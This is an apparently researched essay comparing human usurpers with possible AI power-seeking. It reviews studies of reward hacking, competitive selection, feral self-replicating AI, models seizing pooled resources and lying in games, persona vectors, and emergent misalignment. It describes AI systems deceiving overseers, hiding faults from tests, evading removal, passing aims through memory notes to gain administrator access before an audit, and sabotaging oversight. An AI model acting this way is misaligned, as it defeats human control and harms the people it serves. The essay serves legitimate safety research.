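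In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes considers a future AI built somewhat like a brain, in which one algorithm learns about the world and another keeps adjusting the system's desires to match the rewards it receives. The longer the second algorithm runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. If human approval were part of the reward, the system might eventually kidnap people's families to force them to approve.

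Developers could stop adjusting the system's desires before that stage. Byrnes thinks this would help against reward hacking but create other problems, because the result would depend on the order in which the system learned things and on how it extended its concepts to unfamiliar situations. He also describes agents that prevent the adjustment themselves, as he does by avoiding cigarettes so that he never comes to want them.

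Turner and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of training. If training is short or never reaches certain situations, a model can end up with various habits that happened to score well. If training goes on long enough and explores everything, fewer motives survive other than those that track the score. Today's language models are closer to the first case, since developers normally fix the weights before release. Byrnes's machine is more likely to meet the seizure condition, because control over whoever gives the reward would be worth a lot to it, which raises W directly. In Turner's cases, W depends on which habits training left, and these will include ambition only if it helped with the tasks or came along with something that did.

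### Choosing among finished models

Hendrycks focuses mostly on competition between companies and between countries. He imagines one firm telling its AI agent never to break the law, and another telling its agent only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes outperform the first, and firms that use such agents will gain on their rivals. He adds that a product can spread merely by appearing useful. As competition pushes firms to hand over more decisions to AI, he expects the successful agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules.

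Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about crashes and governments impose strict rules. Security failures exposed after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would erode its safety too, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version of the argument, Boudry (2025) adds that even hostile governments would have no use for weapons that pursued their own aims and turned on their makers.

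These examples show that competition doesn't have to make products dangerous. But they depend on failures being visible and harming the company's own customers, as a plane crash does. An AI system that quietly deceives its owner produces no visible failure, and one that breaks the law on its owner's behalf harms someone else. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more varied uses than a reactor and that its engineers understand it less well. They reply that varied uses also bring varied tests and rules, none of which favours selfishness.

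Buyers and regulators can judge models only by their behaviour. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, warn that behavioural testing is poor at finding rare catastrophic failures, even where humans control every step of the "breeding". For example, if a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses will miss it about 90% of the time. The market would then hardly select against that failure until it had occurred in real use.

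Situationally aware models, which understand what they are and how people select them, could also hide their faults. Boudry and Friederich object that a model would hide selfishness only if it was already selfish, so this can't explain where the selfishness came from. Their reply to Hendrycks is correct, but it offers little reassurance if the selfishness came from somewhere else, such as a faulty score during training. They accept that their argument doesn't rule out such cases.

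At this level, Hendrycks's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. A company wants an agent that makes money for it, so it has no reason to prefer one that keeps the money or enjoys giving orders. It may well prefer one with fewer scruples. In Carlsmith's terms, the market could weaken inhibition without adding ambition. Weaker inhibition raises W, as greater ambition would.

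### If deployed agents competed

The two sides are closest on what would happen if AI systems reproduced without human control. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral, and they agree with Hendrycks that many generations of such competition would favour systems that resist being switched off. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. An old example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Both parasites and parasites of those parasites evolved in it.

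They disagree about how near AI development is to this. One case that worries Müller and colleagues is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the system is still a breeding programme, because which agents have successors depends largely on how well they do on coding tests that humans chose. Müller and colleagues also think that the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. People bred cattle for milk and sheep for wool, which made the animals no harder to control, but they are selecting AI for intelligence. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed human players and are as easy to control as ever. This shows that skill alone doesn't bring a wish to escape, but a chess program can only play chess, so it is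 weak evidence about agents that can use a computer freely.

Another objection is that anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues observe that later users may favour versions that attract attention or slip past filters, even if the original company selected for docility. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers with different tastes bred crops and dogs without anything going feral, and that a model selected by criminals still serves human purposes. He is right that this selection isn't blind, but it could still produce models that are good at evading control, which would matter if one later escaped its users.

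Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to copy themselves. Copying alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions, because instances with identical weights and instructions have no inherited differences for selection to act on. A feral population would begin to evolve only when its members altered themselves or one another. It might then evolve fast. In a statement about the *Evolvable AI* paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that such systems could pass on improvements they had acquired or designed, while organisms have to wait for useful mutations.

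Trying to remove AI systems that copy themselves could make matters worse, just as antibiotics breed resistant bacteria, because the copies that evade removal are the ones that multiply. Boudry accepts this and expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. That record is encouraging, but computer viruses cannot plan. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for a measurable test of when a deployed system has become able to evolve, so that regulators would know when to step in. Without one, it is hard to settle whether Boudry or his critics are right about how far AI is from that point.

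### The AI that seizes power is not an average one

Even if selection made most AI systems more decent than most people, the ones that seized power would not be typical. Davidson raises this objection to his own comparison. He expects future systems to have better values than humans on average, but he is much less certain what those values will be, and a wider spread puts more of them at the bad extreme.

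In an invented example of the effect, decency among humans follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while decency among AI systems has mean 1 and standard deviation 3. Any human or AI system that scores below −2 would take over given the chance. About 2% of the humans fall below that line, with an average score of −2.4, compared with 16% of the AI systems, with an average of −3.6. The AI systems are better on average, yet a larger share of them would seize power, and those that did would be worse than the humans who did.

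However, Davidson thinks that willingness to seize power depends mainly on how strongly an agent feels bound to cooperate and respect the law, and only partly on how good its long-term aims are. A successful AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent aims. Humans who seize power are more likely to be self-obsessed and callous, and some are vengeful or sadistic. Developers have no reason to train these traits into an AI. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he presents the argument as a rough research note.

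## Language models given authority over others

A language model's training text includes histories of tyrants, ministers' memoirs and novels about palace intrigue, so it contains many examples of vanity and cruelty even if developers never train the model to show either. If someone tells the model that it is a king or a manager, it may respond as the kings and managers in those texts would. An analogy to human psychology could therefore hold even though the model has no ancestors and no status drive.

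Imitation wouldn't necessarily reproduce how powerful people really behave. Writers say more about tyrants such as Caligula than about ordinary officials, and they also write a lot about how rulers ought to behave. A model trained on this writing could act worse or better than a typical official, depending on the context. Its later training as a helpful assistant also affects how it behaves. Since 2025, several teams have therefore put models in positions of power in games and simulations and recorded what the models did.

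### Taking more when nobody can object

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. People give away about 28% on average. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) put eight language models in the dictator's position. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction and ran each one ten times, for up to 100 answers per model and setting. They also tried eight system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), eight amounts and eight units.

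Most of the models usually split the money equally. When they didn't, they tended to give away more than half, and only Alibaba's Qwen often favoured itself. Google's Gemini became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous. These models were therefore not copying the average human player. They may have been copying what people say is fair, or their later training may have made an equal split the safe answer.

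Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect. A long one that DeepSeek uses for its own product made four of the eight models markedly more generous. Gemini also gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". A stable desire for money would hardly depend on an abbreviation, so at least some of these choices reflect the wording more than any preference.

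The dictator game ends after one decision. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses a longer game, based on a laboratory experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Four instances of a model share a pool of $120 for 12 simulated months. Each month they take money out, and the remainder doubles, up to a maximum of $120, so the pool stays full if they leave half of it. It collapses if they leave less than $12. When all four are equals, each may take up to $30 a month. In another version, three workers choose first, and a boss who sees what they took chooses last under the same $30 limit. In a third version, a king chooses last, after three peasants, and may take everything that is left.

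The table gives the average number of months the pool survived, over five runs in each condition.

| Model | Four equals | Boss | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
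| Mistral Large 3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

Selfishness alone does not explain this apparent corruption of the models by power, because even a thoroughly selfish king would hold back until the last month. Each month a player earns a third of what he takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. Taking an extra dollar therefore gains the king 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 of a dollar that month and costs the three peasants 3/4 of a dollar between them. Suppose the peasants have taken $12 each and left $84. A king who takes all of it earns $28 and ends the game. If he takes $24 instead, he earns 8 + 15 = $23, the remaining $60 doubles to $120, and he can do the same every month, for a total of $276. In terms of the seizure condition, p is 1, W is 28 and C is 276.

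The kings that emptied the pool at once were therefore shortsighted as well as greedy. In a separate test, each of six models chose the sustainable plan over an immediate grab on at least 92% of the questions, so they could do the reasoning when asked. Borah concludes that the dominant agent's behaviour, not poor reasoning, caused the collapses. The prompt may also have contributed, since it gave the king a formula for his payoff "this month" and set no goal for the whole year.

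Borah also compared the first month with the original experiment, in which 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o took $17.40, o3 took $12.60 and GPT-5 took $25.80, while Llama took $60 and GPT-4o-mini $72.60. However, the humans played only one round, so they had no future income to protect. A model that took the same amount with eleven months to come showed less restraint than they did. In a version where the pool consisted of the players' own contributions, the human kings took $0.63 on average. Borah didn't run that version with models, though it would be a good test of whether models copy people's respect for property.

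In another version, the king announced the size of the pool before the peasants chose. Kings played by six models gave a false figure in 108 of 115 months, and most of the models understated it. But the prompt stated that the figure did not need to be true, which comes close to suggesting a lie. Lying didn't measurably reduce how long the pool lasted, but it gave the kings a larger share.

### What the rules change

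Limiting GPT-5's power protected the pool but did not make the model generous. As a king, it exhausted the pool in less than four months on average. As a boss, it took close to the $30 maximum every month, but the pool lasted the whole year because the workers took only about $9 each.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, added pay, punishment and elections to a different game. Each of five agents receives 20 tokens a round and chooses how many to put into a common fund, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among them. A contributor gets back 0.32 of each token it puts in, so an agent earns more by keeping its tokens, although everyone gains if all contribute. One agent is the manager, who sees how much each of the others contributed and can spend tokens to fine or reward them. Each token the manager spends takes three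 tokens from the target or gives it three. In most versions, the agents vote on the manager every five rounds, after speeches and private messages.

The researchers tested six models over 20 rounds, with at most five trials of each set-up. Grok 3 contributed in 16% of its turns without a manager and in all of its turns with one. The direction of the effect matches human experiments, in which punishment also sustains cooperation.

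When the manager's job paid a salary of 5 extra tokens a round, more agents privately offered favours for votes. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made no such offers without the salary, but made 7.2, 4.2 and 1.4 per 100 turns with it. Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 and Claude's from 20 to about 24, while GPT-4o made no offers in either case. Economists have long argued that people put more effort into winning a well-paid office, and most of these models fit that pattern. But some of the offers were mild. In one that the researchers counted as a deal, Claude asked for another agent's vote and promised to reward cooperators if elected, as many human candidates do in public. The agents carried out only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end.

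The researchers also compared open punishment with anonymous punishment, in which agents lost tokens without learning who had taken them or why. They counted a promise as broken when an agent contributed clearly less or more than it had announced. Under anonymous punishment, the rate of broken promises rose from zero to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok. Qwen broke about 21% of its promises under both conditions. The paper also gives figures for DeepSeek and Gemini, although its list of runs for this experiment includes neither. The increases are small, and without estimates of the variation between trials it is hard to tell them from chance. The rates also cover the honesty of every agent in the group, so they are not evidence that managers abused their power.

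Seyedin and colleagues found that groups made up of a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Incumbents won because challengers split the remaining votes, not because copies of the same model united behind them. In another experiment, the researchers gave one model permanent authority over four workers from a different model. Across all six pairings, the managers recorded no punishments and no rewards, which is not what we would expect from an abusive boss.

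No group of people played this exact game, so the sizes of these effects cannot be compared with human results. The most elaborate simulation also lacks a human comparison. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had between 21 and 28 agents act as institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and the courts, while a game master decided the results of their actions. The template labelled communist concentrated power in the executive, the one labelled socialist had a mixed economy with an elected parliament, and the one labelled US federal had a federal government with separate branches. The researchers warn that these templates do not represent real countries.

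A judge model then read 28,112 segments of the transcripts. A run counted as corrupt if at least one segment met the thresholds for an offence such as bribery or embezzlement. The percentages of corrupt runs for two of the six models were:

| Model | Centralized | Elected parliament | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that failed nearly every time under any structure. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the effect of structure depended on the model. GPT-5-mini did worst under the centralized government, and Claude did worst under the federal one. Under the centralized government the two models differed by 65 points, which is more than structure changed the rate for either of them. Each rate also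 comes from only 8 to 12 runs. If six runs out of ten are corrupt, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 26% to 88%.

The exception, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, was corrupt in every run. The researchers suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm any structure, but this doesn't fit well with the other results. A Qwen model with 9 billion weights did better under the elected parliament, and Claude, which is much more capable than either, did far better in all three settings.

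The scoring rule makes high rates easy to reach, because a run counts as corrupt if even one segment meets the thresholds. The main results come from 180 runs of about 156 segments each. If 0.5% of segments met the thresholds independently, 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁶, or about 54%, of the runs would count as corrupt. In a check on 200 segments, human annotators agreed with 82% of the judge's positive labels, and the judge flagged 74% of the cases the annotators identified. It is also unclear whose corruption the judge was flagging. One of the rubric's positive examples describes fuel smugglers bribing transport officers, which an honest ministry could be reporting as an event in the story.

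### Rank in conversation

Imitation might show up more clearly in speech than in decisions about money. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) had six models simulate conversations between people of unequal rank, using 14 pairs of roles such as principal and teacher. The study looked for four effects that psychologists have found in humans.

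In human groups, leaders say "we" more often and "I" less often than followers do. Four of the six models showed the same pattern. When GPT-4.1 spoke as the senior partner, words such as "we" and "our" made up 3.7% of what it wrote, compared with 2.9% when it spoke as the junior partner. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 1.7% as the senior partner and 2.3% as the junior. People of lower rank also tend to adapt their style to their superiors'. Most of the models adapted to their partners, but the juniors did not adapt significantly more than the seniors.

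The other two effects concern influence. Senior speakers changed their partner's mind in 18% to 31% of conversations, depending on the model, and junior speakers did so in 16% to 25%. Models also agreed to unsafe requests about 2 to 4 percentage points more often when a superior made them. Vijjini and colleagues compare this with Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which people gave what they believed were severe electric shocks because an authority told them to. The effect is in the same direction, but the stakes were lower, since one of the unsafe requests was for a dirty joke. These results also measure only whether the weaker party defers, not whether the stronger party abuses its position.

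Instructions could change some of this. When the researchers told GPT-5 not to show the effect, senior and junior speakers each persuaded it less than 2% of the time, and it agreed to almost no unsafe requests. The gap between the ranks narrowed because GPT-5 became harder for anyone to influence. The same instruction worked much less well on a small Llama model, which senior speakers still persuaded in 21% of conversations and junior speakers in 16%.

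Vijjini and colleagues attribute the persuasion and compliance effects mainly to pretraining, because two kinds of later training produced similar results. This would fit the idea that models absorb deference from human text. The evidence is indirect, though, because the comparison didn't include a model that had only been pretrained.

### Motive, imitation or obedience to the prompt

A model that takes from others in a simulation may do so to gain money or rank. It may instead be continuing a story about a powerful person, or following its prompt. The use of "we" is the clearest case of imitation, because no model gained anything by it.

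The models' behaviour in the games is harder to explain that way. Borah repeated the king's game with two models after replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names. GPT-4o-mini still took nearly everything, and GPT-4o still took about 30% of what the peasants left. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru removed the political labels for GPT-5-mini and also found a broadly similar pattern. So words like "king" don't seem to trigger the behaviour, at least in these models. The models could still be imitating how people act when facing such payoffs.

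Obedience accounts for much of what happened in the elections. The prompt told every agent to "Maximize your own total earnings", which a paid office increases. Even an unpaid office had some value, because a manager who gets others to contribute more also earns more. Claude's deal-making without a salary, which Seyedin and colleagues describe as a political appetite, could therefore also have been an attempt to follow the prompt. Deal-making fell when the office cost 3 tokens a round, whereas people with a status drive will often pay for rank. Charging for the office was the closest any of these experiments came to testing for such a drive, and it gave little sign of one. In the dictator game, where the prompt didn't tell the models to enrich themselves, they mostly chose equal splits.

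The reason a model acts as it does makes little difference to the harm its present conduct causes. If a model in charge of a fishery takes all the fish, the village goes hungry whether the model was greedy, playing a part or following a badly written instruction. The owner can measure how often this happens in the conditions where the model will be used.

The explanations lead to different predictions under new conditions. GPT-4o's behaviour as king shows that a good record can be misleading. In one of its runs, it took about $15 a month for most of the year and wrote that restraint would keep the pool healthy. In the twelfth month it took about $75 and wrote that sustainability no longer mattered. Someone who concluded from the first eleven months that it valued fairness would have predicted the twelfth incorrectly.

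If a model really wanted power, its behaviour should follow the seizure condition. It would act when its chances were good, whatever its assigned role, and a heavier penalty for failure might deter it. A model playing a usurper would be more erratic. It might attempt a hopeless coup because the scene called for one, then ignore an easy opportunity in a context that resembled routine paperwork. Rewriting its role could be enough to stop it, whereas a model with its own ambition would keep that ambition under the new role. The danger from an obedient model would depend on its instructions, and most of the risk would come from whoever wrote them. These causes can also combine, because reinforcement learning would strengthen imitated ambition if it raised the model's score.

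The experiments are weak evidence about such changes. Tokens buy a model nothing and nobody punishes it after the game, so W and L have no realistic values. Some models may have recognized that they were in a test. The results also vary too much to support a general claim about language models. Under identical rules, GPT-4o kept the pool going for a year and Mistral Large 3 emptied it in a month. None of the studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, and several are preprints that may not have been peer reviewed. A more informative experiment would offer models an office that brings no points and no control over anyone's earnings, and count how many still campaign for it.

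## Human selves and AI personas

A man who wants the throne usually still wants it after changing jobs. Political historians take this for granted, just as they assume he keeps the same body, memory and reputation from year to year. Sima Yi served the ruling family of the Chinese state of Wei for about forty years. When a rival regent pushed him aside, he pretended to be senile. In 249, when the regent left the capital to visit a tomb, Sima Yi, by then about seventy, seized the city.

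Benedict Arnold's betrayal also depended on a long memory. In 1777 the American Congress promoted five junior officers over him, and in 1780 he tried to hand the fortress at West Point to the British. Resentment was one of several motives. His reputation from earlier battles helped him get the command he meant to betray.

If a language model has no lasting self, this counts against analogies with Sima Yi and Benedict Arnold but hardly affects the analogy with a mutinous garrison. A patient usurper like Sima Yi has to keep the same aim for years while hiding it, and an embittered lieutenant like Arnold has to remember the insult. An unpaid garrison can mutiny in an afternoon without any plan made before that day.

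### What lasts in a model and what changes

A released model's weights normally stay fixed, and so do the habits that training left in them. The rest of an instance's behavior depends on the text in its context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls language models memory-less functions. Given the same text, the same weights produce the same probabilities for the next word, whatever the model wrote yesterday. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, a program that builds the prompts, calls tools and keeps track of the work. If the harness saves notes and puts them into a later prompt, they serve the new instance as a memory, roughly as a diary does for a person with amnesia.

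The context also sets the model's role, tone and apparent aims. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that a question about what the chatbot wants is a question about a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) credit this and several other early accounts and turn the idea into a theory of training. In their theory, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

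An AI model's apparent goal can come from a story. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. They think it very unlikely that training rewarded an interest in paperclips, but stories about AI takeover often mention them.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain. The network may be like an operating system, which runs characters and has no aims of its own. It may instead be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could abandon the role. Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might pick whichever character best achieves something that training rewarded, such as keeping users engaged. That aim would persist when the character changed, even if none of the characters had it.

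One of their experiments suggests that some preferences also affect what the model writes when it isn't speaking as the Assistant. They wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it tends to choose if a coin landed heads and one it tends to avoid if the coin landed tails, then had the model finish the message instead of replying to it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome with the preferred task, while the same network before its later training usually gave the two outcomes about even odds.

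### Measuring a persona

A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, called activations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found particular directions in the space of these numbers linked to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to compute such a direction, called a persona vector, by subtracting the average activations for responses that don't show the trait from the average for responses that do. If v is the vector and h the activations, adding αv to h strengthens the trait when α is positive and weakens it when α is negative.

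Marks and colleagues write that prompts, in-context examples and training can all shift a model along the same persona vectors. A role that lasts for one conversation and a trait that training has made permanent can therefore look alike inside the model.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar subtraction to measure how far a model is from its default character. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, with five versions of the instructions for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction given by the difference between the average activations for the ordinary Assistant and for the other roles.

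They then simulated 100 conversations, of up to 15 turns each, on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was trying to make them misbehave. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where the model was before. If so, a character is unlikely to brood from one exchange to the next. But their analysis didn't use the earlier position as a predictor, and each message was a reaction to the conversation so far.

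Giving a model a different role can greatly change its behavior. The three models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of a set of harmful questions, but the rate rose to 65–89% when a prompt first gave them a character likely to comply. A demon character gave more harmful answers than an angel character, though both were about equally far from the Assistant, so distance alone doesn't determine how harmful a character's answers are.

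Lu and colleagues also found a way to hold a model near its default character. If v is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is a chosen minimum, they replace the activations h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

The formula changes nothing when h·v is at least τ, and otherwise adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. In two of the models, this cut harmful responses to the role prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. No government has ever been able to adjust a general's mental state directly in this way.

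### Narrow training, broad change

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior almost everywhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with vulnerable code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight other fields, with 6,000 examples in each. They tested the models on 44 prompts, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused the effect.

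To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the training. The feature that most strongly controlled the misconduct activates on speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better.

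In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% (one answer in 240) after training on good advice. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved Gemma model raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%.

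Most of the features that could do this involved a pursuit of power and control. One of them made a Gemma model declare "One world, one people, all worshipping me". A character that training brought out for another reason can therefore also be ambitious. The researchers chose which features to test partly because their descriptions sounded harmful or manipulative, so the results don't show how often this happens.

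Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Training on those pages didn't reliably cause the misconduct, but training on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. This may be because the model treats a villainous answer given as the Assistant as evidence of what the Assistant is like, whereas a story about a villain describes someone else.

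Marks and colleagues discuss the view that this kind of training works roughly like updating on evidence. In an invented example, a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would write vulnerable code 50% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time, so each vulnerable example multiplies the odds of malice by 10. After three examples, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1000:99, a probability of about 91%. If the user asked for vulnerable code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the odds would not change. This fits the finding that permission to cheat limits the spread of misconduct.

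Marks and colleagues think the comparison of training with updating is somewhat too strong. In Vetter's experiments, most answers remained harmless even after training on thousands of bad examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misconduct that follows narrow training as broad but uneven across questions. They could use a model's activations before that training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly.

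Wang and colleagues reversed the change with far less training than it took to cause it. After 120 examples of secure code, the rate of misconduct in the model they had trained on vulnerable code fell to 0.1%. The same number of good answers about health, a subject unrelated to the original fault, reduced it to 0.5%. Human character rarely changes this quickly. An officer who learns to falsify invoices doesn't usually start wanting to take over the world, and if he did, a few hours of honest bookkeeping wouldn't change him back.

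### Whether failures point the same way

A usurper's offences have a direction, because they all bring him nearer to power. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the mistakes of language models have one too. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is what the model gets wrong consistently, and variance is what differs between attempts. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

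Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Bigger Qwen3 models were more consistent than small ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more consistent, and sometimes less, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

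Their measure of incoherence for programming is the share of a model's average squared error that comes from variance. Suppose a model's code passes a check with probability q, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the incoherence is q. A model that passes 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9 on this check, while one that passes 10% of the time has 0.1, because the weaker model fails more predictably. By the same arithmetic, an agent that tried to seize power in one out of ten identical situations would score 0.9, even if it planned each attempt carefully.

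RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this technical sense of the word is far from the ordinary one. He adds that no result from the experiments could have justified conclusions about future systems. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, which have different causes and remedies. A commenter on RobertM's post found it odd to call more capable models less coherent while the industry competes to have them finish ever longer tasks. METR measures the length of the tasks models can finish by how long they take skilled humans. In 2026 it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early Claude Mythos, up from a few minutes for GPT-4.

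The critics are right that the measure doesn't detect aims, but the arithmetic above can't explain one of the experimental results. When Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same programming task into longer and shorter ones, the longer ones were more incoherent even though their scores were similar. Small deviations seem to accumulate unless something corrects them, which would affect a long plot as much as any other long task. The experiments are less informative about a model whose training rewarded the wrong goal, because their tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would come to dominate where the scoring is faulty.

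### How an aim could last

An AI can carry out a plot over many sessions only if it has the same aim in each one. If the aim returns in each new session with independent probability r, it lasts through 20 sessions with probability r²⁰, which is 12% when r is 0.9 and 82% when r is 0.99. For Sima Yi, r was practically 1, because he remained the same person from day to day. For a model whose character depends heavily on the latest message, r could be much lower, which would make a long-held ambition less likely than in a human.

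Shifting personas do not protect against a quick seizure of power. If one session in 10,000 brings out a character that would misuse its access, a million sessions will bring out about 100 such characters. Shifting personas also make a good record less informative. A general's twenty years of honourable service are evidence of his character, but a model that has handled a million coding requests has mostly shown how it handles coding requests. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat at programming. These models scored 0% for misconduct on the study's main test, but had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

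Long tasks can restore continuity by keeping one context going for many hours. Memory files carry information from one session to the next, and messages carry it between instances. Developers have good commercial reasons to provide all three, because an assistant that loses track of a project between sessions isn't much use. But a note instructing the next instance to get administrator access before the audit could pass that aim to an instance that would not otherwise have had it.

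A grudge may not need memory. Marks and colleagues worry that if people seemed to have mistreated the Assistant, a model could portray it as resentful, or even as taking revenge on its developer. Each new instance could reach this view afresh by reading about the mistreatment, whereas Benedict Arnold's grudge depended on his remembering what Congress had done to him.

More reinforcement learning might also make models' aims more durable. Marks and colleagues saw no sign during 2025 that personas had become a worse guide to behaviour, but they think much more training could produce aims that belong to no character. Those aims would not depend on which role a prompt brought out.

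### A test for lasting aims

Researchers could test for a lasting aim by starting with a model that pursues something nobody asked for, such as collecting more permissions than its task requires. They would give it the same task under a different role and wording, then again in a new session without notes. In another session, the model would receive only a summary written by the instance that did the earlier work, and an unrelated model would receive the same summary for comparison.

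| What happens to the aim | What probably carries it | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| It disappears when the prompt changes | The role | Different instructions |
| It returns only with the summary, in both models | The notes | Editing the notes |
| It returns only with the summary, and only in the original model | The notes and the weights together | Editing the notes or retraining |
| It returns under new prompts, without notes | The weights | Retraining |

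An aim that returns without notes most resembles Sima Yi's. One that depends on notes could still sustain a long plot, but the system's owner can read and delete the notes, which the regent could not do with Sima Yi's memory. If the aim doesn't return, it may still exist but depend on a cue that the new prompts lacked, like the labels in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues. The test therefore needs many different prompts, including some that resemble a real opportunity to gain power.

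## Reasons to seek power that need no drive for it

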